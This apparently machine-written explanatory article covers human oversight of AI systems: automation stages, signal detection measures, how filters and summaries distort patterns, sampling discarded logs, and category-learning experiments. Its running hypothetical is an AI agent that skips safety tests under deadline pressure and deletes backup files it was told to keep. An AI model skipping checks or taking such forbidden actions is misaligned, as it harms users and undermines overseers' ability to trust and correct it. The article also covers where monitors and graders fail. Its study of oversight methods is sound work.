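# Automated Evidence Gathering and Human Pattern Detection in Oversight

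## What is automated, and how pattern detection is measured

In human oversight, a person reviews a system's behaviour to notice and correct what is wrong. The system may be an autopilot, a program that reads medical scans, or an AI agent, which is a program that carries out a task over many steps on its own. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) observed that people in many fields increasingly regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. A reviewer needs what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) called epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it. A machine now often supplies much of that knowledge through automated evidence gathering,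 which means finding, filtering, ranking, highlighting or summarising material before a person reviews it.

Suppose a company's AI agent repairs software faults and logs every job. Ines reads all 1,000 logs from last month. Paul reads only the 50 that a program flagged as suspicious, so in the same working week he can spend twenty times as long on each. The agent skips a safety test more often when the user has mentioned a deadline. Ines has seen hundreds of ordinary jobs and knows how rare a skipped test is, but she may be skimming by the three-hundredth log. Paul is fresher and sees more misbehaviour per page, but the only ordinary jobs he sees are those the program flagged. Does Paul notice the pattern more or less readily than Ines, and would the answer change if they were reviewing X-rays or radar tracks instead of text?

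### Which part of the work the machine does

The term "automation" is too broad to specify what is automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. The framework sorts these functions into four stages, which follow the order in which a person would handle information.

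In information acquisition, the machine senses, collects or selects raw material, which for Paul means fetching the logs and forwarding some of them. In information analysis, it combines the material into an assessment, for instance that skipped tests have become more common since Tuesday. In decision selection, it chooses or recommends a response, such as suspending the agent, and in action implementation it carries the response out. Each stage can be automated a little or a lot. A program may suggest three responses to Paul, or pick one and proceed unless he objects. Researchers call how much of a task the machine does the degree of automation, which is higher when the machine reaches later stages and when it does more at each one.

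Searching and filtering belong to acquisition. A search program retrieves the logs that match a query, and a filter withholds the logs that fail some test, but the logs Paul receives are the originals and he still has to work out what they mean. Highlighting belongs to the same stage but restricts him less, because the whole log stays on the screen and a coloured band only draws his eye to part of it. Ranking also removes nothing, but in practice it acts as a filter if Paul reads only the first 50 entries.

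The boundary between the stages is less sharp than this suggests, because a filter has to score each log, and scoring is a small piece of analysis. The filter belongs to the first stage because it replaces Paul's work of choosing where to look. If the program also prints its score beside the log ("87% likely to be a violation"), or uses a highlight whose colour stands for a probability, it begins to replace his assessment as well.

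A summary involves both of the first two stages. To write "the agent skipped tests in 14 jobs, mostly because the test server was down", a program must select 14 jobs out of 1,000, which is acquisition. It must also decide that the 14 events are of one kind, count them and attach a cause, which is analysis. Paul therefore receives a conclusion instead of the evidence a filter would have given him. An error in the filter would leave him missing a log, while an error in the summary could leave him with a false statement that may show no sign of being wrong. Summaries also complicate the study of human pattern detection, because when a summary reports a pattern, the program has already detected it and Paul only has to decide whether to believe it.

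### Patterns and targets

A target is a single item that a reviewer can recognise on its own, such as a tumour or a wrong answer. A pattern is a regularity across several items that no single item shows. The agent's habit of skipping tests more often under a deadline is a pattern. Any one log with a skipped test and a hurried user looks like an excusable lapse, and the habit appears only when someone compares how often the agent skips tests with and without a deadline.

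Writers on oversight disagree on whether the word covers looking for both targets and patterns. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) restricted it to human judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. The judge is looking for a target, in this case a bad recommendation. A single hearing cannot show whether the algorithm has been harsher on one group of defendants all year. Gaube and colleagues used a wider definition. They separated real-time oversight, in which someone halts or corrects single outputs (a radiologist who fixes an AI-written report on one patient), from systemic oversight, in which someone follows the system over many tasks and retrains or redesigns it. Their examples of what systemic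 oversight covers are drift in a model's behaviour and fairness between groups, which are both patterns. The wider definition is more useful here because a person who reviews only single outputs could approve every one and still miss a pattern in the agent's behaviour.

The distinction between a target and a pattern depends on the unit of review. If an agent tries the same failing command thirty times in a 400-step log, the repetition is a pattern across steps, but to a reviewer who judges whole logs, the log is a single recognisable target. Experiments mostly measure how well reviewers find targets, which are far easier to plant and score, and the results may not hold for patterns.

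### Perceptual and symbolic material

Evidence also differs in how people take it in. Reviewers judge perceptual evidence, such as scans, photographs, radar tracks and engine sounds, by looking or listening, and they read symbolic evidence, such as text, numbers and code. All four combinations of this distinction and the earlier one occur in oversight work.

| | Perceptual material | Symbolic material |
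|---|---|---|
| Target | A tumour in one CT scan | A log line in which an agent deletes a file it had orders to keep |
| Pattern | A faint smear in the same corner of many scans from one machine | An agent that skips tests more often when users mention deadlines |

A rough test is whether typing out the evidence would lose information. A log can be retyped without loss, but nobody can find a tumour from a verbal description of a scan unless the person describing it has already found it.

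Graphs are hard to classify by this test because their content is symbolic but their form is perceptual. A chart of skipped tests per day contains only numbers, which a table would preserve, yet the reader sees the rise at a glance. A graph can also move evidence across the other distinction by turning a regularity scattered over 1,000 logs into one spike, which a reviewer can spot as a target. But someone has to choose what to plot, and a chart of skipped tests by day would not reveal a habit that depends on deadlines. Maps, heat maps and the screenshots that some agents leave in their logs are also mixed cases, and an experiment that uses them needs a description of what its participants had to judge.

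### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

To judge whether Paul detects faults better than Ines, we need a measure that doesn't rise just because he is more willing to report them. Signal detection theory provides one. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) noted in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies whenever a person must tell two kinds of stimuli apart, such as in industrial inspection, medical diagnosis and information retrieval. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to AI oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, where the task is to detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

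In signal detection theory, the thing to detect is called the signal and everything else is noise. When a reviewer checks logs for faults, objecting to a faulty log is a hit and objecting to a sound one is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of faulty logs the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of sound logs the reviewer objects to.

Behind each answer the theory supposes an inner quantity, which for Paul would be how suspicious a log feels to him. Faulty logs feel more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. Paul objects whenever the feeling passes a certain level, his response criterion. A low criterion gives many hits and many false alarms, and a high one gives few of either. The only way to raise hits while lowering false alarms is to reduce the overlap itself, so that faulty and sound logs feel more different from each other. Sensitivity, written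 d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures that difference as the distance between the two averages in units of standard deviation:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. A companion measure, c, gives the place of the criterion:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A value of zero means the reviewer has no bias toward or against objecting, a negative value means the reviewer is quick to object, and a positive value means the reviewer is slow to object.

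Suppose 100 of the 1,000 logs are faulty, and a reviewer checks them all with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. She flags 80 faulty logs and 180 sound ones. Since z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84, her d′ is about 1.68 and her c is zero.

Next, she gets an aid that carries no information about any particular log, such as a banner reading "violations are up this month". She grows warier, and her criterion drops by half a standard deviation. Her hits rise to about 91% and her false alarms to about 37%. She now catches 91 faulty logs, 11 more than before, and wrongly objects to about 330 sound ones, 150 more than before. Her d′ is still 1.68, because the banner made her more willing to call a log faulty without improving her ability to tell faulty logs from sound ones. An aid that raised her hits to 91% while false alarms stayed at 20% would have raised d′ to about 2.18, but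 a study that reported only hits would show the same result for both aids.

The percentage of correct answers can also mislead. In this example, it falls from 80% to about 66% under the banner, although sensitivity has not changed. Stanislaw and Todorov warned that most common performance measures, including this one, mix sensitivity with bias.

An aid that marks individual logs can lower the reviewer's criterion for objecting to flagged logs and raise it for unflagged ones. If her criterion on the unflagged logs rises by half a standard deviation, she catches about 63% of the faults there instead of 80%, and her false-alarm rate falls to about 9%. She therefore misses more of the faults that the program also missed, even though her sensitivity to them is unchanged. If the flags are good, however, the reviewer and the program together may still separate faulty logs from sound ones better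 than she did alone, so it matters whether a researcher computes d′ for the person or for the pair.

Radiology offers an old precedent for splitting the work by criterion. In 1949 L. H. Garland told the Radiological Society of North America that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that differing response biases were partly to blame. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists were then told to go through all images with a liberal criterion and afterwards re-examine the positive ones with a conservative criterion. A program that forwards anything remotely suspicious to a careful human reader has the same structure, except that the program makes the first pass.

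d′ has its own conditions. It is free of bias only if the inner quantity follows a normal distribution for both signal and noise, with the same spread for each. Yes-or-no answers cannot show whether that holds. For that, the experimenter must ask for graded ratings, which trace the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at several criteria. The area under the resulting curve also measures sensitivity, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. And a reviewer who catches every fault, or never raises a false alarm, has an infinite d′ unless the analyst applies a correction.

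This scheme is harder to apply to patterns. When the signal is a regularity across 1,000 logs, the whole set is one trial, and Ines's week of reading yields a single yes or no. To compute a d′, a researcher needs many sets, some with the regularity and some without, or many reviewers. A yes-or-no answer also does not show what the reviewer noticed. Ines may correctly say that something is wrong with the agent but blame the wrong thing. Studies of patterns therefore need to ask people to state the regularity or apply it to new cases, and scores from these tasks do not convert easily into d′.

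### Losing the loop, leaning on the machine, and not checking

Three terms for what automation does to people recur throughout this literature, and writers sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

The out-of-the-loop effect is the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch an automated process instead of doing the work. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) described it as a state in which the operator has lost situation awareness and can no longer monitor the system efficiently. Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. An operator who has lost it may detect a failure late or miss it, and may not know what to do about it.

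Automation bias occurs when people reach a judgment by using a machine's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", the standard description that Sterz and colleagues cite. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley grouped both under misuse, or overreliance on automation, which they said can result in failures of monitoring or in decision biases. Complacency is one of the monitoring failures, while automation bias is a decision bias.

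Paul could show any one of these conditions without the others. He is complacent if he never opens any of the 950 logs that the program held back, although he knows that it misses a fair number of faults. He shows automation bias if he opens a forwarded log, sees the program's label "harmless retry" and copies the label into his report without reading the steps. He is out of the loop if the program breaks down after six months and he no longer knows what a normal raw log looks like. This can happen even if he has checked every label conscientiously. The conditions also contribute to one another. Gouraud and colleagues treat complacency as one source of the out-of-the-loop problem, along with the decline of vigilance over time.

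Complacency is the hardest of the three to establish, because it may be reasonable to rarely check a machine that rarely errs. Before calling Paul complacent, a researcher has to say how many of those 950 logs he should have opened.

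## How filtering and summarising change the patterns a reviewer can see

How many of the 950 withheld logs Paul should open depends on how the filter changed the evidence and how much effort it takes him to read them. We can work out much of this from probability theory, without an experiment. The arithmetic is the same for X-rays, radar tracks and text, so any difference between perceptual and symbolic material must come from how people process them.

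### Missing items

Suppose the agent deleted backup files on five jobs last month, all for the same customer. Each deletion looks like routine tidying, and only the five together show that something about this customer's account sets it off. The filter keeps each relevant log with probability 0.9. If its misses are independent of one another, the chance that all five logs reach Paul is

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

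The chance that all twenty logs in a pattern get through is about 12%. But Paul may not need the full set. If three of the five deletions are enough to make him suspicious, the chance that he sees at least that many is above 99%. Independent misses therefore rarely hide a habit that repeats many times. They are more likely to hide something like a break-in made of five harmless-looking steps, where each step is needed to make sense of the others.

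The filter's errors on the five logs are probably not independent, because the logs resemble one another and a filter that misses the first will probably miss the rest for the same reason. At the extreme, it keeps all five with probability 0.9 and drops all five with probability 0.1. Paul then receives the complete pattern more often than if the errors were independent (90% instead of 59%), but the chance that he receives none of it rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. A filter can also have a 90% hit rate overall while dropping every log of this kind of deletion, if such logs make up a tenth of all relevant logs and it keeps the others.

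A second filter helps only if it catches relevant logs that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10% of relevant logs would jointly miss 1% if their misses were independent, but 5.5% if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even across companies. The 60% figure measures how often models make the same mistake when both are wrong, rather than how often both are wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) comes closer to measuring the latter. It studies language models that grade other models' answers, and reports that graders from different providers were about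 as correlated as graders from the same one. Two such filters from different companies may therefore still jointly miss more than 1% of relevant logs.

### Distorted samples

A filter can follow its rule perfectly and still create a false pattern. Take 1,000 logs in which deadlines make no difference to whether the agent skips a test:

| | User mentions a deadline | No deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Test skipped | 10 | 90 |
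| Test run | 90 | 810 |

Suppose a deadline appears in 10% of the logs with a skipped test and in 10% of the logs without one, so the two traits are independent. A program forwards every log that has either trait, because both seem worth reviewing. Among the 190 logs that reach Paul, a deadline still appears in 10% of those with a skipped test, but it appears in 100% of those without one, because logs with neither trait were filtered out. Paul therefore sees that the agent skipped tests in 10% of the jobs with a deadline and in all of the jobs without one, and he could reasonably conclude that deadlines make the agent more careful.

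Filtering can make independent variables appear related. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson, who described it in hospital patients in 1946. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) illustrate it in *Collider scope* with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one coin land tails knows the other landed heads.

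The same rule can reverse a real pattern. Suppose the agent skips tests in 30 of the 100 hurried jobs and 90 of the 900 others. The true rate is three times higher with a deadline, but Paul's pile would show a rate of 30% with a deadline and 100% without. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a reversal in medical research. Among users of a symptom-tracking app, people who took ACE inhibitors, a blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection. Among only the users who had taken a test for the virus, the drug appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that different kinds of people entered each sample.

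How far a filter distorts an association depends on the share of each cell of the table that it forwards. Write s(AB) for the share forwarded among logs with both traits, s(A) and s(B) for logs with only one, and s(0) for logs with neither. The odds ratio, a standard measure of association that equals 1 when two traits are independent, changes as follows:

odds ratio in the pile = true odds ratio × [s(AB) × s(0)] / [s(A) × s(B)]

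The program above forwards nothing from the last cell, so the multiplier is zero. If the two traits have exactly multiplicative effects on a log's chance of selection, the multiplier is 1 and the association is unchanged. One such program would forward all 100 logs with a skipped test and a random tenth of the other 900. Paul would still have 190 logs to read, but a deadline would now appear in 10 of the 100 logs with a skipped test and in 9 of the 90 without one.

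Milder selection distorts patterns less. Munafò and colleagues simulated a health study that recruited about 500,000 of 9 million people, in which two unrelated traits influenced who took part. Under their strongest settings, none of 100 simulated studies had a 95% confidence interval that contained the true value of zero. But the false association was tiny, with an average regression coefficient of −0.008, and a person reading cases would never notice it. A program that withholds every log of a certain kind selects far more strongly than a voluntary survey.

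Ines's skimming is safer in this respect. If she skips logs at random, she has fewer cases to compare, but the proportions stay the same on average. They may not if she picks logs to confirm a hunch, which psychologists call hypothesis-dependent sampling.

### What a summary can contain

A summary replaces the logs with something shorter, and a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what the shorter version can contain. Let X be what Paul wants to know (whether deadlines change the agent's behaviour), Y the logs, and Z a summary that a program wrote from those logs alone. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which seeing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. The inequality is

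I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps all the information about X in the logs. For the deadline question, the four counts in the table above are enough. Suppose the summary instead reads "the agent skipped tests in 100 of 1,000 jobs, and users mentioned a deadline in 100". Both statements are true, but the number of jobs in both groups could be anything from 0 to 100, so Paul cannot tell whether the agent skipped tests more often when users mentioned a deadline.

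Even a summary that compares the two groups accurately can mislead if it merges cases that differ. Suppose the agent skips tests in 10% of small repairs when the user is hurried and 5% when the user is not, and in 40% and 30% of large repairs respectively. Of the 100 hurried jobs, 90 are small repairs, while 600 of the 900 unhurried jobs are large ones. Overall, the agent skips tests in 13% of hurried jobs and about 22% of unhurried ones. The totals show the opposite of the pattern within each kind of repair, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

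The inequality does not apply if the summarising program uses anything besides the logs. A program that also has records of last year's jobs could give Paul information that this month's logs do not contain.

The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem. As *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it, every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever the decision, finds the source at least as useful as a degraded version of it. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker draws every valid inference from the evidence without spending time or effort. The data processing inequality assumes the same idealised reader, whom *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) describes as "a perfectly rational observer". Ines has only a week to read 1,000 logs and can't draw every valid inference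 from them, so neither result settles whether she should read summaries or the source.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that processing can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. One example is Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate the whole grid, but a limited one does better by learning the recurring shapes that move across it. Finzi and colleagues had neural networks in mind and ran no tests on human readers, but their argument fits Ines's position, because the four counts are in her logs and she may never extract them. The inequality limits what a summary contains, but a person may still learn more from the summary than from the source. This is most likely for questions that the summary's designer foresaw.

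### When a smaller pile helps

Filtering increases the share of faulty logs among those the reviewer sees. If 100 of the 1,000 logs are faulty and the filter forwards 90 of those along with 90 sound ones, the share rises from one in ten to one in two, and Paul has more than five times as long for each log.

Filtering also reduces the load on Paul's working memory, which holds the things he is comparing. To notice that five deletions concern the same customer, he has to remember one when he reaches the next. In random order, five related logs are on average about 167 places apart among 1,000 logs, and about 30 apart among 180 if the filter keeps all five.

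This gain can be set against the loss. Let f be the probability that the filter keeps a relevant log, and let r be the probability that a reviewer notices and remembers a relevant log that is in the pile. Paul registers more of the pattern than Ines if

f × r(Paul) > r(Ines)

Suppose Ines skims the logs and registers 60% of the relevant ones, while Paul registers 95% of the relevant logs he receives. With f at 0.9, Paul registers 85.5% of all the relevant logs. His chance of registering all five is about 46%, and hers is about 8%. Paul's modest advantage on a single log becomes a large one on the whole pattern because the probabilities multiply. If Ines were the more thorough reader, the same multiplication would work against Paul. He also has no chance of seeing the pattern if the filter never passes this kind of log, because f is then zero for the pattern, whatever its average.

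The comparison depends on the relevant logs showing the pattern by themselves, as the five deletions do. The deadline habit is a difference in rates, so to see it Paul also needs to know how often the agent runs its tests. If the filter forwards only the 100 logs with skipped tests and 10 of them mention a deadline, he cannot tell whether 10 is many. Spending more time and attention on each log would not help him, but knowing what share of all jobs have a deadline would.

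### When opening the source is worth it

Paul can sometimes guard against these problems by opening the original log behind a summary, but that takes time. Let p be the probability that the summary is wrong about a job, q the probability that he would catch the error by opening the log, L the loss he would prevent, and c the cost of looking. Opening the log is worth it when

p × q × L > c, or equally, p > c / (q × L)

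If checking a log takes Paul 10 minutes, an uncaught error takes 600 minutes to repair, and he catches 80% of the errors he looks for, he should open logs when the probability of an error, p, is above about 2.1%. With a summariser that errs on 5% of jobs, he should open every log, and 1% of jobs end with an uncaught error. With a better summariser that errs on 2% of jobs, he should open none, and 2% of jobs end with an uncaught error. Although uncaught errors double, Paul is still right not to check, and the average time spent on checking and repairs falls from 16 minutes per job to 12.

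A reviewer may even be right to accept the output of a machine that is less accurate than he is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, modelled a person who earns a reward γ for a correct decision, pays a penalty β for a wrong one, and spends effort λ if he works out the answer himself. He does best to accept the AI's answer when

P(AI correct) ≥ P(human correct) − λ / (γ + β)

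Suppose a correct answer gains a reviewer 1, a wrong answer loses 1, and the effort of checking counts as a loss of 0.2. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time should then accept the answers of an AI that is right 85% of the time. If the effort and stakes are as stated, this is not a mistake, although Holstein and colleagues call it overreliance because the decisions are worse than they could be. It becomes a problem when the reviewer does the checking but the employer bears the losses from errors, because the reviewer will then check less often than the employer would want.

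Paying reviewers for accuracy is a poor way to close that gap. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that if pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the machine's error rate. If the machine errs a tenth as often, the minimum pay is ten times higher. Under more elaborate accuracy-based schemes, the necessary pay still grows without limit as p approaches zero. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors in a small share of the tasks and paying a bonus for each one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer's incentive to look then depends on how many errors the employer plants, although the scheme works only if the reviewer cannot tell planted errors from natural ones. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human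 and Artificial Intelligence*, found that an organisation that wants human effort may do better to invest less in the AI's reliability.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* appears to contradict the claim that reliability should reduce checking. It calculates how operators in a flight simulation should divide their attention when one of several tasks is automated, and finds the same best strategy at every level of reliability. Under the threshold rule, Paul's best strategy also stays the same when p falls from 5% to 3%, because he still opens every log, but it changes once p crosses the threshold.

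If Paul knows which summaries are doubtful, he can do better than checking all of them or none. Suppose the 2% average comes from a tenth of jobs with an error rate of 15% and the rest with about 0.6%. If he opens only the doubtful tenth, he spends an average of one minute per job and cuts uncaught errors from 2% to 0.8%. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI tools in regulated firms, supports this with measurements. When a tool gave no confidence signal, reviewers had no basis for checking less than all of its output. Requiring it to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share to 49%. Errors stayed within the chosen limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

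### Sampling the discarded items

Paul can catch a false statement by opening its source, but he can't catch an omission this way because there is no statement to check. He has to look through the discarded logs, and the threshold rule counts against doing so. If 1% of them are faulty, opening one at random saves about 5 minutes on average and takes 10. But that calculation treats each log only as a target. A single find may also reveal a whole class of logs that the filter drops every month, which would save much more time than one repair.

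The remedy is to draw discarded items at random. If a type of log makes up 1% of the pile, each draw misses it with probability 0.99, and n draws all miss it with probability 0.99^n. For a 95% chance of at least one find, Paul needs

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

or 299 draws. The number hardly depends on the size of the pile once the pile is large. From 100,000 discarded logs, 299 is a sample of 0.3%. Paul's pile has only 950, of which about 10 would be of this type, and since he would not draw the same log twice he needs about 245. That is a quarter of the pile and five times his normal reading. If he can spare only 50 draws, his chance of a find is about 39% in any one month, but it reaches 95% after six months if the fault persists.

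The figure of 299 assumes that Paul recognises the fault when he sees it. If he recognises it 60% of the time, he needs 498 draws. He also needs more draws if one case is not enough to reveal the pattern. For a 95% chance of at least five cases, he needs a little over 900 draws.

Lawyers face a version of this problem when a classifier picks out the documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion", and says a sample of 2,399 documents estimates it to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating the share that closely takes a much larger sample than finding one relevant document. Some review teams stop when a random sample of the unreviewed pile contains nothing relevant, and otherwise retrain the classifier and test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted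 Reviews* (2021) warns that this rule fails when teams repeat the test until they pass. If 1% of the pile is still relevant, a sample of 299 documents passes by luck about 5% of the time. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one lucky pass is 40% if retraining does not improve the pile.

Random draws also correct the distortion described earlier, because Paul then sees the ordinary logs that his comparison lacks. Planted errors cannot correct it, and they keep him alert only to faults that someone has already thought of. A random sample can include faults that nobody expected.

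### Predictions for experiments

If these arguments are right, the effect of a filter should depend on the kind of pattern. When the relevant items show the pattern by themselves, reviewers who read a filtered pile should do better than those who read everything, and their advantage should grow with the size of the full pile. When the pattern is a difference in rates, they should do worse, even if the filter makes no errors, but adding a random sample of ordinary items should restore much of the lost performance. An experiment that uses only single targets cannot detect this reversal.

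Reviewers who read a summary should do well at detecting the patterns it reports, but little better than chance at detecting those it omits. With plenty of time, reviewers who read the source should match them on the reported patterns and outperform them on the omitted ones. Under time pressure, source readers may do worse than summary readers on both.

Checking should become less frequent as the machine becomes more reliable, and more frequent when checking takes little effort or an error would be serious. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort or the consequences of an error were more salient. Holstein and colleagues tested incentives with 180 participants who classified distorted photographs. A bonus for correct independent answers reduced overreliance when the researchers reserved it for images on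 which the AI had low confidence, while a flat bonus led participants to pursue the bonus at the expense of accuracy.

Perceptual and symbolic material might also differ in how long they take to check. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot on a scan in seconds, while a reviewer who doubts a sentence in a summary may have to read a 400-step log. If checking time is the main difference, the gap should narrow when a summary links each claim to the exact line of the log, or when checking a highlight means scrolling through hundreds of image slices.

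## Learning experiments on who chooses the examples

Paul and Ines might learn different amounts even from the same logs, because Ines can follow up a suspicion by choosing which log to open next, while Paul reads whatever the program forwards. Psychologists have studied this difference in category-learning experiments, where people see labelled examples and work out what separates the categories. Participants have to apply the rule to new cases, so the experiments measure how well they detect patterns. The task is easier than most oversight work in one respect, because participants learn the right answer after every example.

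### What a yoked design separates

One possible benefit of choosing is better evidence. Suppose the agent skips a test on every repair above a certain size and on none below it, and Ines wants to find the cutoff. If she always opens a log from the middle of the range where the cutoff could still lie, each log halves that range. After n logs, the fraction of the range that remains is

1 / 2^n

If she opens logs at random instead, and both the repair sizes and the cutoff are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the average fraction that remains is

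2 / (n + 2)

After eight logs, choosing leaves 0.4% of the range and random reading leaves 20%.

Choosing may also change how a person thinks, for instance by making her pay closer attention or by forcing her to decide what she is looking for. A comparison between people who choose and people who get random examples can't isolate this effect, because the choosers also have better evidence. A yoked design can. The experimenter pairs each person in a third group with one chooser and shows them that chooser's examples, with the same labels and in the same order. The choosers' lead over the random group then splits into two parts:

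choosers − random = (yoked − random) + (choosers − yoked)

The yoked group's lead over the random group measures how much the chosen evidence helps someone who did not choose it. The choosers' lead over the yoked group measures what choosing adds when the evidence is identical. Choosing would add nothing for a perfect reasoner, since anyone who sees Ines's eight logs can narrow the cutoff to the same 0.4%. Paul is in much the same position as a yoked participant, except that his examples come from a program rather than another learner.

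### The antenna task

*Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010) reports a yoked experiment with 180 students at New York University. The students had to learn whether each "loop antenna" for an old television received channel 1 or channel 2. Each antenna was drawn as a circle with a line through its centre, and the size of the circle and the angle of the line varied. In each of eight blocks, the students saw 16 antennas with their channels and then classified 32 more without feedback.

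Students in the active group designed their own examples by adjusting the size and angle of an antenna with the mouse, then clicked to reveal its channel. They had more control than Ines has over her logs, and were more like a reviewer who can give the agent invented jobs and watch what it does. Students in the passive group saw antennas that a computer chose at random from the two categories. Each student in the yoked group saw the antennas designed by a partner in the active group.

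For half of the students, a single feature decided the channel. Large circles, for example, received channel 2 whatever the angle of the line. Psychologists call this a rule-based category. The other half had an information-integration category, which required weighing both features together. How large a circle had to be for channel 2 depended on the angle of its line, so the boundary between channels was diagonal on a plot of size against angle. The single-feature rule is easy to state, but the diagonal boundary is hard to put into words because size and angle have no common unit.

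The active students did better than both of the other groups on both kinds of category. With 30 students in each group, the test statistics in the report correspond to roughly these gaps, in standard deviations:

| | One feature decides | Both features decide |
|---|---|---|
| Active over passive | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Active over yoked | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Yoked over passive | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

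The yoked students therefore learned no more from the antennas their active partners chose than the passive group learned from random ones. The diagonal boundary was hard even for the active students, who averaged 75% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

By the second block on the one-feature rule, and by about the sixth on the diagonal boundary, the active students were choosing informative examples, closer to the true boundary than random choices would have been. Active students who sampled closer to the boundary also tended to score higher, with correlations between distance and accuracy of −0.42 on the one-feature rule and −0.80 on the diagonal boundary. Among the yoked students, distance had no reliable relation to accuracy. On the one-feature rule their correlation was positive, at 0.36, and those with the most informative examples were among the worst performers.

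Extra viewing time may explain some of the gap between active and yoked students. An active student could adjust an antenna for as long as she liked before learning its channel, while a yoked student saw it for only a quarter of a second before the label appeared. Markant and Gureckis kept this difference because pilot tests suggested that passive students learned much less well when they faced the same physical demands. That result also makes it unlikely that moving the mouse helped the active students.

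### Evidence chosen to test someone else's idea

In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) proposed hypothesis-dependent sampling as a more specific explanation than attention or motivation. When people choose evidence to test their own hypothesis, that evidence can be very useful to them but much less useful to someone who holds a different one.

Suppose Ines suspects that the agent skips tests on large repairs. She opens 20 logs of large repairs and 20 of small ones, all from jobs without a deadline so that deadlines can't affect the comparison. The 40 logs are a good test of her idea. Paul then reads the same logs in the same order, but he suspects that deadlines cause the agent to skip tests. Since none of the jobs had a deadline, he learns nothing about his idea. He could switch to hers, but he can't tell from the logs what she was testing.

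The antenna data offer some support for this account. The 2010 study used each student's answers in one block to estimate the boundary the student seemed to be using, then measured how far the next examples were from it. Active students' examples were closer to their own boundaries than yoked students' examples were to theirs. In every group, students scored higher when the examples were near the boundary they had in mind, with correlations between distance and score ranging from −0.41 to −0.79. Yoked students apparently learned more when their partners' examples happened to be relevant to what they already believed.

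This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the causation could run the other way. Active students' examples tended to cluster around the true boundary as training went on. Yoked students who had already found that boundary would score well, and the examples would also fall close to their own estimates of it. To settle this, an experimenter would have to compare examples chosen to test a yoked student's own hypothesis with examples chosen to test someone else's.

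The same bias can also hurt the person who chooses, if her hypothesis is of the wrong kind. Markant and Gureckis simulated a learner who keeps one rule in mind, remembers the last four examples and strongly prefers rules about a single feature. The simulated learner soon found the one-feature rule, but on the diagonal boundary it kept switching between a rule about size and a rule about angle. If Ines considers only single causes, she might likewise never open the logs that would reveal a combination of two. The simulation does not explain all the human results, however. When the simulated learner considered five rules at once, to imitate an active student, its accuracy rose only on the one-feature rule, while real active students had done better on the diagonal boundary too.

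### Noisy labels and repeated experiments

Choosing examples near a suspected boundary is efficient only if the answers are reliable. If 2% of labels are wrong, the chance that all eight labels in a halving search are right is

0.98^8 ≈ 0.85

If 10% of the labels are wrong, the chance falls to about 0.43. A single false label sends the search into the wrong half of the range, and the search stays there unless the learner goes back to check.

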